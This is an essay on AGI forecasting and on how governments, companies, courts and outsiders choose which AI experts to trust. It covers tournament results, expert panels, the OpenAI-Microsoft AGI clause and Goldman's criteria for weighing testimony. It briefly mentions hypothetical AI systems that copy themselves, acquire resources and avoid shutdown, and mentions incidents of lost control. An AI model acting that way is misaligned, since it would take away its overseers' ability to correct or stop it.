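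People who expected very rapid progress have made checkable predictions too. "AI 2027", a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research, includes many figures and dates. The organisation that produced it, the AI Futures Project, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026). On quantitative measures, progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about eighteen months. The organisation judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

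The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, while AI 2027 overestimated it. These errors are not equal, and they can't be used to rank the two groups. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, when its writers could already see how good language models had become, and its predictions for that year covered only the next few months. The tournament's participants stopped revising their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. AI 2027's writers also graded their own predictions, and no superforecasters answered the same questions for comparison. The 2025 predictions were the least dramatic part of the scenario, which ends with superintelligence.

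The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists gave it 9%, but Hadshar reports that only five AI specialists answered. Forecasters with good general records evidently don't all agree about AI. Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI by 2030 a 31% chance in January 2023, though it used a different definition and ChatGPT was already out.

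### Does short-run accuracy carry over to the long run?

To see whether the most accurate forecasters held a different view of extinction, the institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that already had answers and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate group was about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

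Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave a different result. According to Hadshar, the people who scored best also gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of specialists (only five people). If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at long-range forecasting, this supports the lower figures. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may just know how the others in their small community think, after years of discussing forecasts together.

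There is still a case for trusting people with good short-run records. They have shown that they can turn scattered evidence into sensible probabilities, which a professorship or a job at an AI company does not show. They did not choose their careers because they feared or admired AI, so selection effects should distort their views less. Some selection effects remain, however. For example, three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Anyone who ignores track records because the question is unusual needs another basis for deciding whom to trust, and specialists have no record on extinction either.

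The case against starts with Tetlock's own finding that political forecasts were close to chance about five years ahead. When the tournament took place, the year 2100 was 78 years away. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for the outcome are hard to find. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition are not met for the same reason.

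Doubting dramatic predictions helps forecasters in short tournaments but could be a handicap in predicting AGI. On most questions about the next year or two, the safest guess is that things will stay much as they are, and "no change" beat the individual participants in 2025. AGI, if it comes, would be an exception to this pattern, so a record built on ordinary years is weak evidence of whether a forecaster would recognise it in advance. A specialist who follows the field closely might recognise it sooner, but might also predict dramatic changes that don't happen.

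Very small probabilities are also hard to judge. Karger says that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how well people can tell a risk of 1% from one in a million. To illustrate this, he asked Luisa Rodriguez during their interview to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The comparison moved her estimate by a factor of at least fourteen, in this case towards the real figure of around one in 50,000, but there is no known frequency of AI-caused extinction to compare with.

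Waiting will hardly help to decide between 3% and 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the specialists will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. The evidence in favour of the superforecasters will be

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

which is almost nothing. By the same measure, the result on the MATH benchmark favoured the specialists by 21.4 to 9.3, or about 2.3 to 1. One school mathematics test says more about which group forecasts AI better than the survival of the human race would, but it bears on a different question.

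An event in the next few years that both sides agree would be informative might help. The institute looked for such events in its project with the 22 worried and sceptical participants, but the best question it found could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25 between them. One question came close to mattering to both sides: whether an independent body would conclude by 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if that happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

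The same participants agreed on more than their estimates of disaster by 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. For the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come. People who expect a disaster within decades should also expect earlier signs of it, so records of short-run accuracy could in principle help show which side is right about the timing. So far, though, the two sides' forecasts for the next few years have been too similar to tell them apart.

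## Whom do governments and companies consult, and who says they are left out?

Governments have to pick advisers on AI long before anyone can tell which experts were right. They mostly choose by credentials, field, nationality, gender and independence from industry. None of the selection rules described here requires a record of accurate forecasts.

### The EU's expert group of 2018

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. When the Commission published the guidelines in April 2019, one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked them in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He called the process "ethics washing", a show of ethics that helps companies put off real regulation.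 He counted four ethicists in the group and said industry had far too much influence.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger says Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry members and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well, and the guidelines refer only to "critical concerns".

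The passage on the long run also became weaker. The group's December 2018 draft gave examples of longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and an AGI that improves itself without supervision, and stated that members disagreed about how serious the listed concerns were. The main text of the final version recommends regularly assessing long-term concerns but doesn't name any. AGI and superintelligence appear only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for general-purpose AI models, and lawmakers had to add them later.

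This is one participant's account, and he lost the argument. Metzinger was also defending his own discipline when he complained about the number of ethicists. Philosophers can help decide whether a state should ever score its citizens, but they have no special ability to judge whether a self-improving AGI is realistic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on extinction risks, was in the group and took that prospect seriously, so the footnote may reflect real disagreement and not just pressure from industry. Metzinger's other objection, that companies should not help to set the limits on their own products, would hold however many philosophers were in the group.

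### Three official panels

Governments now draw on three newer bodies for scientific advice on AI.

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 100 contributors | 40 members | 60 members |
| How governments are involved | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appointed members from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission chose members after an open call |
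| Balance | A range of perspectives and disciplines | Region, gender and level of development, with at most two members per nationality | Gender and nationality, with at most three members per country |
| Subject | General-purpose AI | AI outside the military | General-purpose AI models covered by the AI Act |

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that the independent experts, not the governments that nominated advisers, had full discretion over its content. The previous edition's senior advisers, who disagreed widely about AI, included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Daron Acemoglu, who expects small economic gains from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards it as a normal technology.

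With such a mix of advisers, a report can show ministers that experts disagree but can't settle which side to believe. On whether people might lose control of AI, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts think it implausible, others think it likely, and a third group gives it a modest chance but wants governments to pay attention because the harm would be so severe.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. According to the United Nations FAQ, they looked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, but also considered gender, geography and nominations from governments. The appointed panel has 19 women and 21 men. UNRIC, a UN information service, reports that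 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 and that there was an objection to the panel's mandate.

The UN groups the members' backgrounds into core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the group with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Other members include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who also sat on the EU's 2018 group, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online.

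The panel wrote its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about three months. The report mentions AGI in passing, in a list of things people have meant by "AI". Its long-term outlook is a single bullet point that lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology", without dates or probabilities, while children's rights get several pages. The panel does warn that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, so it says more about how advanced AI might behave than about when AGI will arrive.

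The panel is unlikely to make a bolder forecast, partly because its members had to reach broad consensus, and people who disagree about AGI can most easily agree to say little about it. Another reason is that the panel is not allowed to examine military AI, although rivalry between armed forces could affect how carefully anyone builds AGI.

A broad panel also has to summarise fields that few of its members work in. The UN panel used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters to describe AI's effect on the economy. In its main text, the panel gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth by 2030, but in a footnote it describes the same 1.2% as the economists' median forecast for productivity growth as a whole, which would include gains unrelated to AI. A minister who read only the main text would get far too high an estimate of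 AI's contribution.

### Who sits on the EU panel

The EU panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act. Applicants needed expertise in general-purpose AI or its effects, and a doctorate or equivalent experience (Agence Europe, *European Commission is looking for 60 members for its AI expert panel*, 2025). The European Commission (2025) accepted sociotechnical as well as technical expertise, including knowledge of fundamental rights and equality. Many of the members it chose are computer scientists, but the panel also includes the legal scholar Michèle Finck, the economist Jakub Growiec and the philosopher Judith Simon.

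The Commission does not let anyone who works for an AI provider join. The UN accepts people from the private sector if they disclose their interests, and those it has accepted include Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. The EU's rule avoids the problem Metzinger complained about, but it also keeps out the people who see new models before release. Their absence matters more for judging next year's models than for judging the long run.

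The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as their chair. According to the University of Cambridge, he and four other panel members belong or used to belong to another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Those five are a minority of the 60 members, and an official who wants advice on dangerous models has good reason to ask people who study them. But people who choose to study catastrophe are likely to be more worried about it than their colleagues, and a rule against industry ties doesn't correct for that.

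The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and doesn't mention AGI, though one of its recitals lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks. The EU panel has dealt with topics closer to AGI than its remit suggests. The European Commission called a special meeting for 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

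Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. If all three issue the same warning, a government should not treat it as three independent judgements.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Companies have sometimes needed an expert's verdict on AGI to apply a contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report of a more concrete test. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved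 AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 the companies added an outside check. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. A positive verdict would have had several effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
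- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI.

Both companies had a reason to care who sat on the panel, because OpenAI would have gained from a yes and Microsoft from a no. The announcement named no members and gave no rules for choosing them.

Who should have been on the panel would have depended on the definition of AGI. If AGI meant the ability to earn $100 billion in profit, the panel would have needed accountants and market analysts. Under the charter's definition, it would have needed people who could measure how well machines do most paid work, a job for labour economists as much as computer scientists. Neither definition would have required the panel to predict the long-run future. Its members would have been classifying an existing system, which they could have done well without knowing whether AGI would be good for humanity.

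In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no independent panel remains to declare AGI. The provision had lasted six months. By linking payments to dates and a cap, the companies avoided having to agree on what AGI is.

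### What the court let Stuart Russell discuss

The day after that amendment, Elon Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland, California. He had sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken their promise to keep it a charity. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted the court to limit OpenAI's conversion into a commercial company.

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell as an expert witness, for a fee of $5,000 an hour according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). He was the only expert Musk called to address AI technology directly, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that before he testified, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. According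 to AIChief, she set this limit because OpenAI's lawyers objected.

He could still tell the jury about other dangers, including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks and systems whose goals differ from their makers'. He also said that pursuing AGI was in tension with safety. ABC News quotes him as saying that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage".

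An American judge can exclude an expert's opinion because it doesn't help the jury decide the case or because its method is unreliable. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have been concerned with relevance. SecurityWeek reports that she warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, since the technology was not on trial. The jury had to decide what OpenAI's founders had promised, which doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. Her ruling is therefore not evidence that Russell lacks expertise on catastrophe.

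A court might also have found a forecast of extinction unreliable. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow lets federal judges ask whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other specialists accept it. Nobody knows the error rate of any method for predicting extinction from AI.

Because of the limit, the jury heard Russell's prediction about whether the first company to reach AGI would pull ahead of its rivals, which was more relevant to the dispute, but not his prediction about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. This was an odd result, because Russell has spent years studying how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Whether one company would pull ahead is mainly a question about competition, on which an economist might be a better witness.

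### "AI safety on whose terms?"

In July 2023, weeks after researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published an editorial in Science called "AI safety on whose terms?". Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson is a sociologist who had led the White House's science policy office. They argued that engineers cannot make AI safe by technical means alone, because harm also depends on the people and institutions that use AI. A model that does what its maker intends can still do damage if the maker's aims are bad. They wrote that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and which values AI should follow. They wanted a public debate that included whether anyone should try to build "god-like" AI.

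"Which risks count" can mean which risks are likely or which deserve money and attention first. Technical knowledge obviously helps with the first question, but engineers have no special authority on the second. Lazar and Nelson's argument is sound on the second question. On the first, they would have to show that engineers are missing something that other people know. Nelson has since had a chance to contribute such knowledge as a senior adviser to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

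Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile argument in "The TESCREAL bundle" (First Monday, 2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through shared ideas about improving the human species and ranking people by intelligence. They argue that wealthy followers made AGI the goal of leading companies and paid for much of the research on its dangers. On their account, people who are optimistic about AGI and people who fear it will cause extinction belong to one small circle, while badly paid data workers, artists whose work companies took without permission, and minorities harmed by biased systems have little say.

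The origin of an idea does not show whether it is true, so the history of eugenics is not evidence of how likely AGI is. The people in the bundle also disagree about nearly everything that matters to a forecast. Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, for example, both have ties to transhumanism but expect very different futures.

Their complaint does give a reason to check how organisers recruit experts. If most people who study a question come from a few linked movements, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The early LEAP surveys, for example, overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism.

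Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do and under what conditions. A system meant to do everything has no such description, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that attempts to build AGI are inherently unsafe and that engineers should build systems with well-defined tasks. A supporter of AGI could answer that computers and new employees are also general-purpose, and that people manage them by checking a sample of what they do and limiting what they can access. Gebru is a computer scientist, so this part of the dispute is between technical experts and is not about who was left out.

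### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best evidence that officials can go wrong by ignoring people without credentials comes from sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills there, and in June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because sheep get rid of caesium quickly once they stop eating it, but the last restrictions on British farms did not end until 2012.

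The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and, in papers including "Misunderstood Misunderstanding" (1992), described what had gone wrong. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass.

The farmers could not have told the scientists about the chemistry, but they knew many other things the scientists had overlooked. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew that the valleys had little grass and that they would need it later in the year. In one experiment, researchers spread a mineral on the ground to absorb caesium and fenced sheep in on the test plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would do poorly in a pen, which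 would spoil the results. The researchers later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Officials assured them it came from Chernobyl. According to Wynne, scientists later accepted that about half of the caesium had other sources, including the fire and old weapons tests. The scientists had also sounded far more certain about their early predictions than they were. This made the farmers, who plan around uncertain weather and prices every year, trust them less.

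In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were experts on hill sheep who lacked certificates. They reject the common use of the case as proof that laypeople have expertise, because calling the farmers laypeople hides the reason for listening to them. A London commuter, with no comparable knowledge, would have had nothing to add to the experiment.

For AGI, the case supports asking people who know things the official experts have missed. A nurse can say which parts of her work a hospital could not currently hand to a machine. Data workers know how carelessly a company checks what goes into its models. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant to how society would respond to more capable AI. Radiologists could have corrected Hinton in 2016. But the farmers had a lifetime's experience of keeping hill sheep, and because nobody has lived with AGI, such experience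 is less able to correct a forecast the further it goes beyond present systems.

### How far experts and the public differ

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults between August and October 2024, and published a comparison of their answers in April 2025. The experts had to have written for or presented at AI conferences and to confirm that their work or research involved AI. Pew says the experts' answers represent only the experts it surveyed.

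| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 56% | 17% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Worry that the government will not regulate AI enough | 56% | 58% |

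Only some of these gaps are disagreements. When 76% of experts and 24% of the public say that AI will benefit them, both groups could be right, because each group is answering about itself. Someone who builds AI for a living may well profit from it while a call-centre worker loses her job. The two groups do disagree about whether there will be fewer jobs, which can be checked in twenty years.

The gap in the first row is also hard to measure. LEAP's experts answered a similar question almost exactly as Pew's did, but 42% of LEAP's public sample expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of Pew's. Pew let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal or that they weren't sure, and nearly half of its public sample did. The surveys also used different samples and were more than a year apart, which may have contributed to the difference. It therefore helps to name the survey when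 contrasting public opinion with that of experts.

Pew's experts also differed by gender, with 63% of the men expecting a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Balancing a panel by gender may therefore change its average opinion, though Pew's figures cannot show which average is more accurate.

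### Better forecasts and the right to a say

People who want wider consultation argue that it leads to more accurate judgements, as it would have in Cumbria, and that people have a right to be heard about decisions that affect them. The two reasons support consulting different people and need different evidence.

The social scientist Scott Page has described when a more varied group will be more accurate. Suppose several people estimate a number and someone takes their average. Then it is always true that

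(error of the average)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the group's average)²

A group's average prediction can be accurate because each member is accurate or because some members guess too high and others too low. Suppose AI will save 10% of nurses' working hours. An economist predicts 12% and an engineer predicts 14%, so their average is 13%, 3 points too high. A nurse predicts 5%, which is further off than either of the others, but the average of all three is 10.3%. If she had predicted 19%, the average would have been 15%, which is worse than the 13% without her.

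Adding people to a panel helps if they know something new or make different mistakes. The public did much worse than specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament. It also tends to expect slower AI progress than experts do, and the tournament's experts had already underestimated that progress. Adding the public's estimates of AI progress would probably have made the average worse, but adding its estimates of how patients or schools will react to AI might have improved it.

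The argument from standing, that people affected by AI should be consulted, does not depend on any of this. It covers illustrators whose trade AI might end and people whom a company exposes to a small chance of death without asking them. The EU has partly separated the roles of expert and stakeholder. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the EU appointed an Advisory Forum of 174 members from universities, civil society and industry alongside the 60 scientific experts. The European Commission says the forum provides the views of stakeholders, meaning people and organisations with an interest in the outcome.

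The scientific panels combine representation with expertise. A limit on members per country makes a panel fairer to governments and may bring in local knowledge about how a technology spreads in Kenya or Chile, but it does little to improve an estimate of when AGI will arrive. The UN has good reasons to include both rich and poor countries, though making more people feel represented does not necessarily make a panel more accurate.

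The usual reply to demands for inclusion, that having a stake in the outcome does not make someone's forecast better, is correct. If an illustrator says there is a 30% chance that AGI will cause human extinction, neither the threat to her livelihood nor any unfair treatment she has suffered is a reason to believe the number. A good forecast also does not give anyone the right to decide. A superforecaster who correctly puts the risk at 1% has no more authority than a bus driver to say whether that risk is acceptable.

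Lazar and Nelson could answer that values matter before anyone makes a forecast, because somebody has to choose the question. The organisers of the 2022 tournament, for example, defined a catastrophe by the number of deaths, so an AI system that left most people alive but poor and powerless would not count. People who fear that outcome have a fair claim to help choose the questions. But once a question is agreed, that claim is no reason to trust their answer over anyone else's.

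Standing is also a poor way to choose a small group, because AGI could affect everyone alive and everyone born later. Illustrators, data workers and people in countries with no AI industry all have a claim to be consulted, and so do people who might die of a disease that AGI would have helped to cure. Future generations may have the most at stake, but nobody can consult them. Anyone speaking for them has to predict what their lives would be like, which again raises the question of who can forecast the long run.

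## How can an outsider decide which claimed experts to trust?

Suppose someone with no training in AI hears two apparent experts contradict each other. One thinks AGI will probably arrive within ten years and could kill everyone, and the other calls that a fantasy. She can't check either claim, and she needs a view before she could learn enough to do so. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone in her position could still have good reason to trust one of them more. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

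- the arguments the two experts offer
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments

Goldman distinguishes statements that only specialists can judge from statements that a novice can judge too. The case for expecting disaster from AGI includes both kinds. Only a specialist can assess whether a neural network has developed a goal its makers didn't intend, but a novice who follows the news can form an opinion on whether rival companies will slow down together.

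An outsider who can't follow the argument can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because people can practise them. In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead gives the example of a brilliant creationist who debates an ordinary student. The student would lose badly, but should hardly change his mind about evolution.

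An outsider is unlikely to learn much about when AGI will arrive by weighing the arguments. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. An outsider who reads the same arguments has no reason to expect to do better, but she can find out which premises the three disagree about.

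### Agreement from other experts

It seems natural to go with the majority, but how much each extra expert adds depends on how they reached their opinion. Belief should change according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(testimony if the claim is true) / P(testimony if the claim is false)

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then endorses it, and that expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Endorsement from a second, independent expert of the same quality raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second expert only repeats the first, the second endorsement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 25%.

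The table shows some cases in between. Each percentage is the chance that the second expert agrees, given that the first has endorsed the claim.

| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| Follows the first four times out of five, regardless of the truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 25% |
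| Checks the first expert's reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Reaches a view independently | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |

Goldman compares the first case to a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The second case shows that an expert can sometimes disagree with the first expert and still add no evidence.

A second expert's agreement can support a claim in two ways. The second expert may have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness, or may have studied the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections fail. Nobody has separate observations of AGI, and many people who expect an intelligence explosion got the idea from I. J. Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. An outsider should therefore ask them which objections they considered, and ask the same of sceptics who all cite the AI winters.

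Agreement among experts is also less informative when they share biases. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* objects that counting experts who share the same cognitive biases is a poor substitute for evidence. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are susceptible to much the same biases as novices. If so, the outsider has these biases too, so they are no reason to prefer her own hunch to the experts' judgment.

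Even with independent experts, the majority can mislead. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Suppose all five were independent, the other two meant yes, and each was as reliable as the independent expert in the table. Each yes would multiply the odds by 3, and each no would halve them (40% against 80%). A listener who started at 10% would end at

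1/9 × 3² × (1/2)³ = 1/8, or a chance of about 11%

So her belief should rise slightly, even though most of the experts said no. With only five experts, replacing one could also have reversed the majority.

### Appraisal by third parties

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that machine learning researchers found the holder competent in their field, but not that the holder can predict the long-run future of AGI.

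The Turing Award doesn't settle the matter either, since Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that such disagreement is a sign of an immature field. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have said that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. They may well be right, but the field's immaturity is also a reason to doubt their own confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

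Third parties can do more by checking parts of an argument. An economist can catch an error in economics even if nobody can vouch for the whole forecast. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, when he published his forecasts in *AI Timelines* (2021). He relied on a series of technical reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed one on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain, and economists reviewed another on explosive growth. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* later found his probabilities reasonable and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. However, Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports and commissioned the reviews itself.

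### Interests and selection effects

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader would be wise to give less weight to favourable conclusions from company-sponsored studies, though companies may have mainly funded research on drugs that already looked promising.

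Every group in the AGI debate has some interest in the answer, and most groups attract people who already lean one way.

| Group | Who tends to join | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | People who think it is possible, often soon | Funding and importance, if AGI is near |
| Safety researchers | People who find the danger plausible | Grants and attention, if the danger is great |
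| AI companies | People willing to bet on the technology | Investment from hype, or lighter regulation from reassurance |
| Public sceptics | People whom editors and readers seek out for their doubts | A reputation for good judgement, if AGI stays far off |
| Forecasters who take up AI questions | People interested in existential risk | Status among other forecasters |

The odds rule shows how much to discount testimony from someone with an interest. Suppose a company head has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.5, so the announcement should raise a listener's probability that AGI is near from 10% to 14%. If the same person said that AGI was far off, against the company's interest, the listener's probability should fall from 10% to about 3%. A safety researcher who says the danger has shrunk, or a well-known sceptic who becomes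 worried, deserves extra attention for the same reason.

Selection effects are less of a reason to distrust specialists if they joined the field because its arguments persuaded them. A reader commenting on *Is my view contrarian?* compared AI risk specialists to theologians, most of whom believed in God before they studied the arguments. Another replied that parents teach their children about God but not about dangerous AI, so people have to encounter the arguments before they believe the conclusion. A third said that anyone who has seen the Terminator films has already encountered the conclusion. An outsider could ask specialists what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds.

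People may also fail to notice their own incentives. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes that rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that worry about AI risk, are averse to thinking about how incentives skew their judgement. He includes his own decision to accept a job at an AI safety organisation as an example.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar complaint about the other groups in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that selection pushes up risk estimates from AI researchers, safety researchers and forecasters, and that a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictive policies have to justify them. That may be a fair rule for debating policy, but it doesn't make estimates more likely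 to be too high than too low. They also have a reputation at stake, since they published the essay in a newsletter called AI Snake Oil.

Since every side has interests, they can't tell an outsider which side is right.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check it even though she can't judge answers in the expert's field, because a statement that is beyond her today can be easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Once some experts have proved themselves in this way, novices also have reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend. Nobody has yet proved themselves in this way on the long-run future of AGI, so there are no proven experts whose trainees or recommendations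 novices could trust.

An outsider can eventually check shorter-term forecasts. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If he is right, he will have predicted his own industry a few years ahead. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that he knows whether AGI will turn out well.

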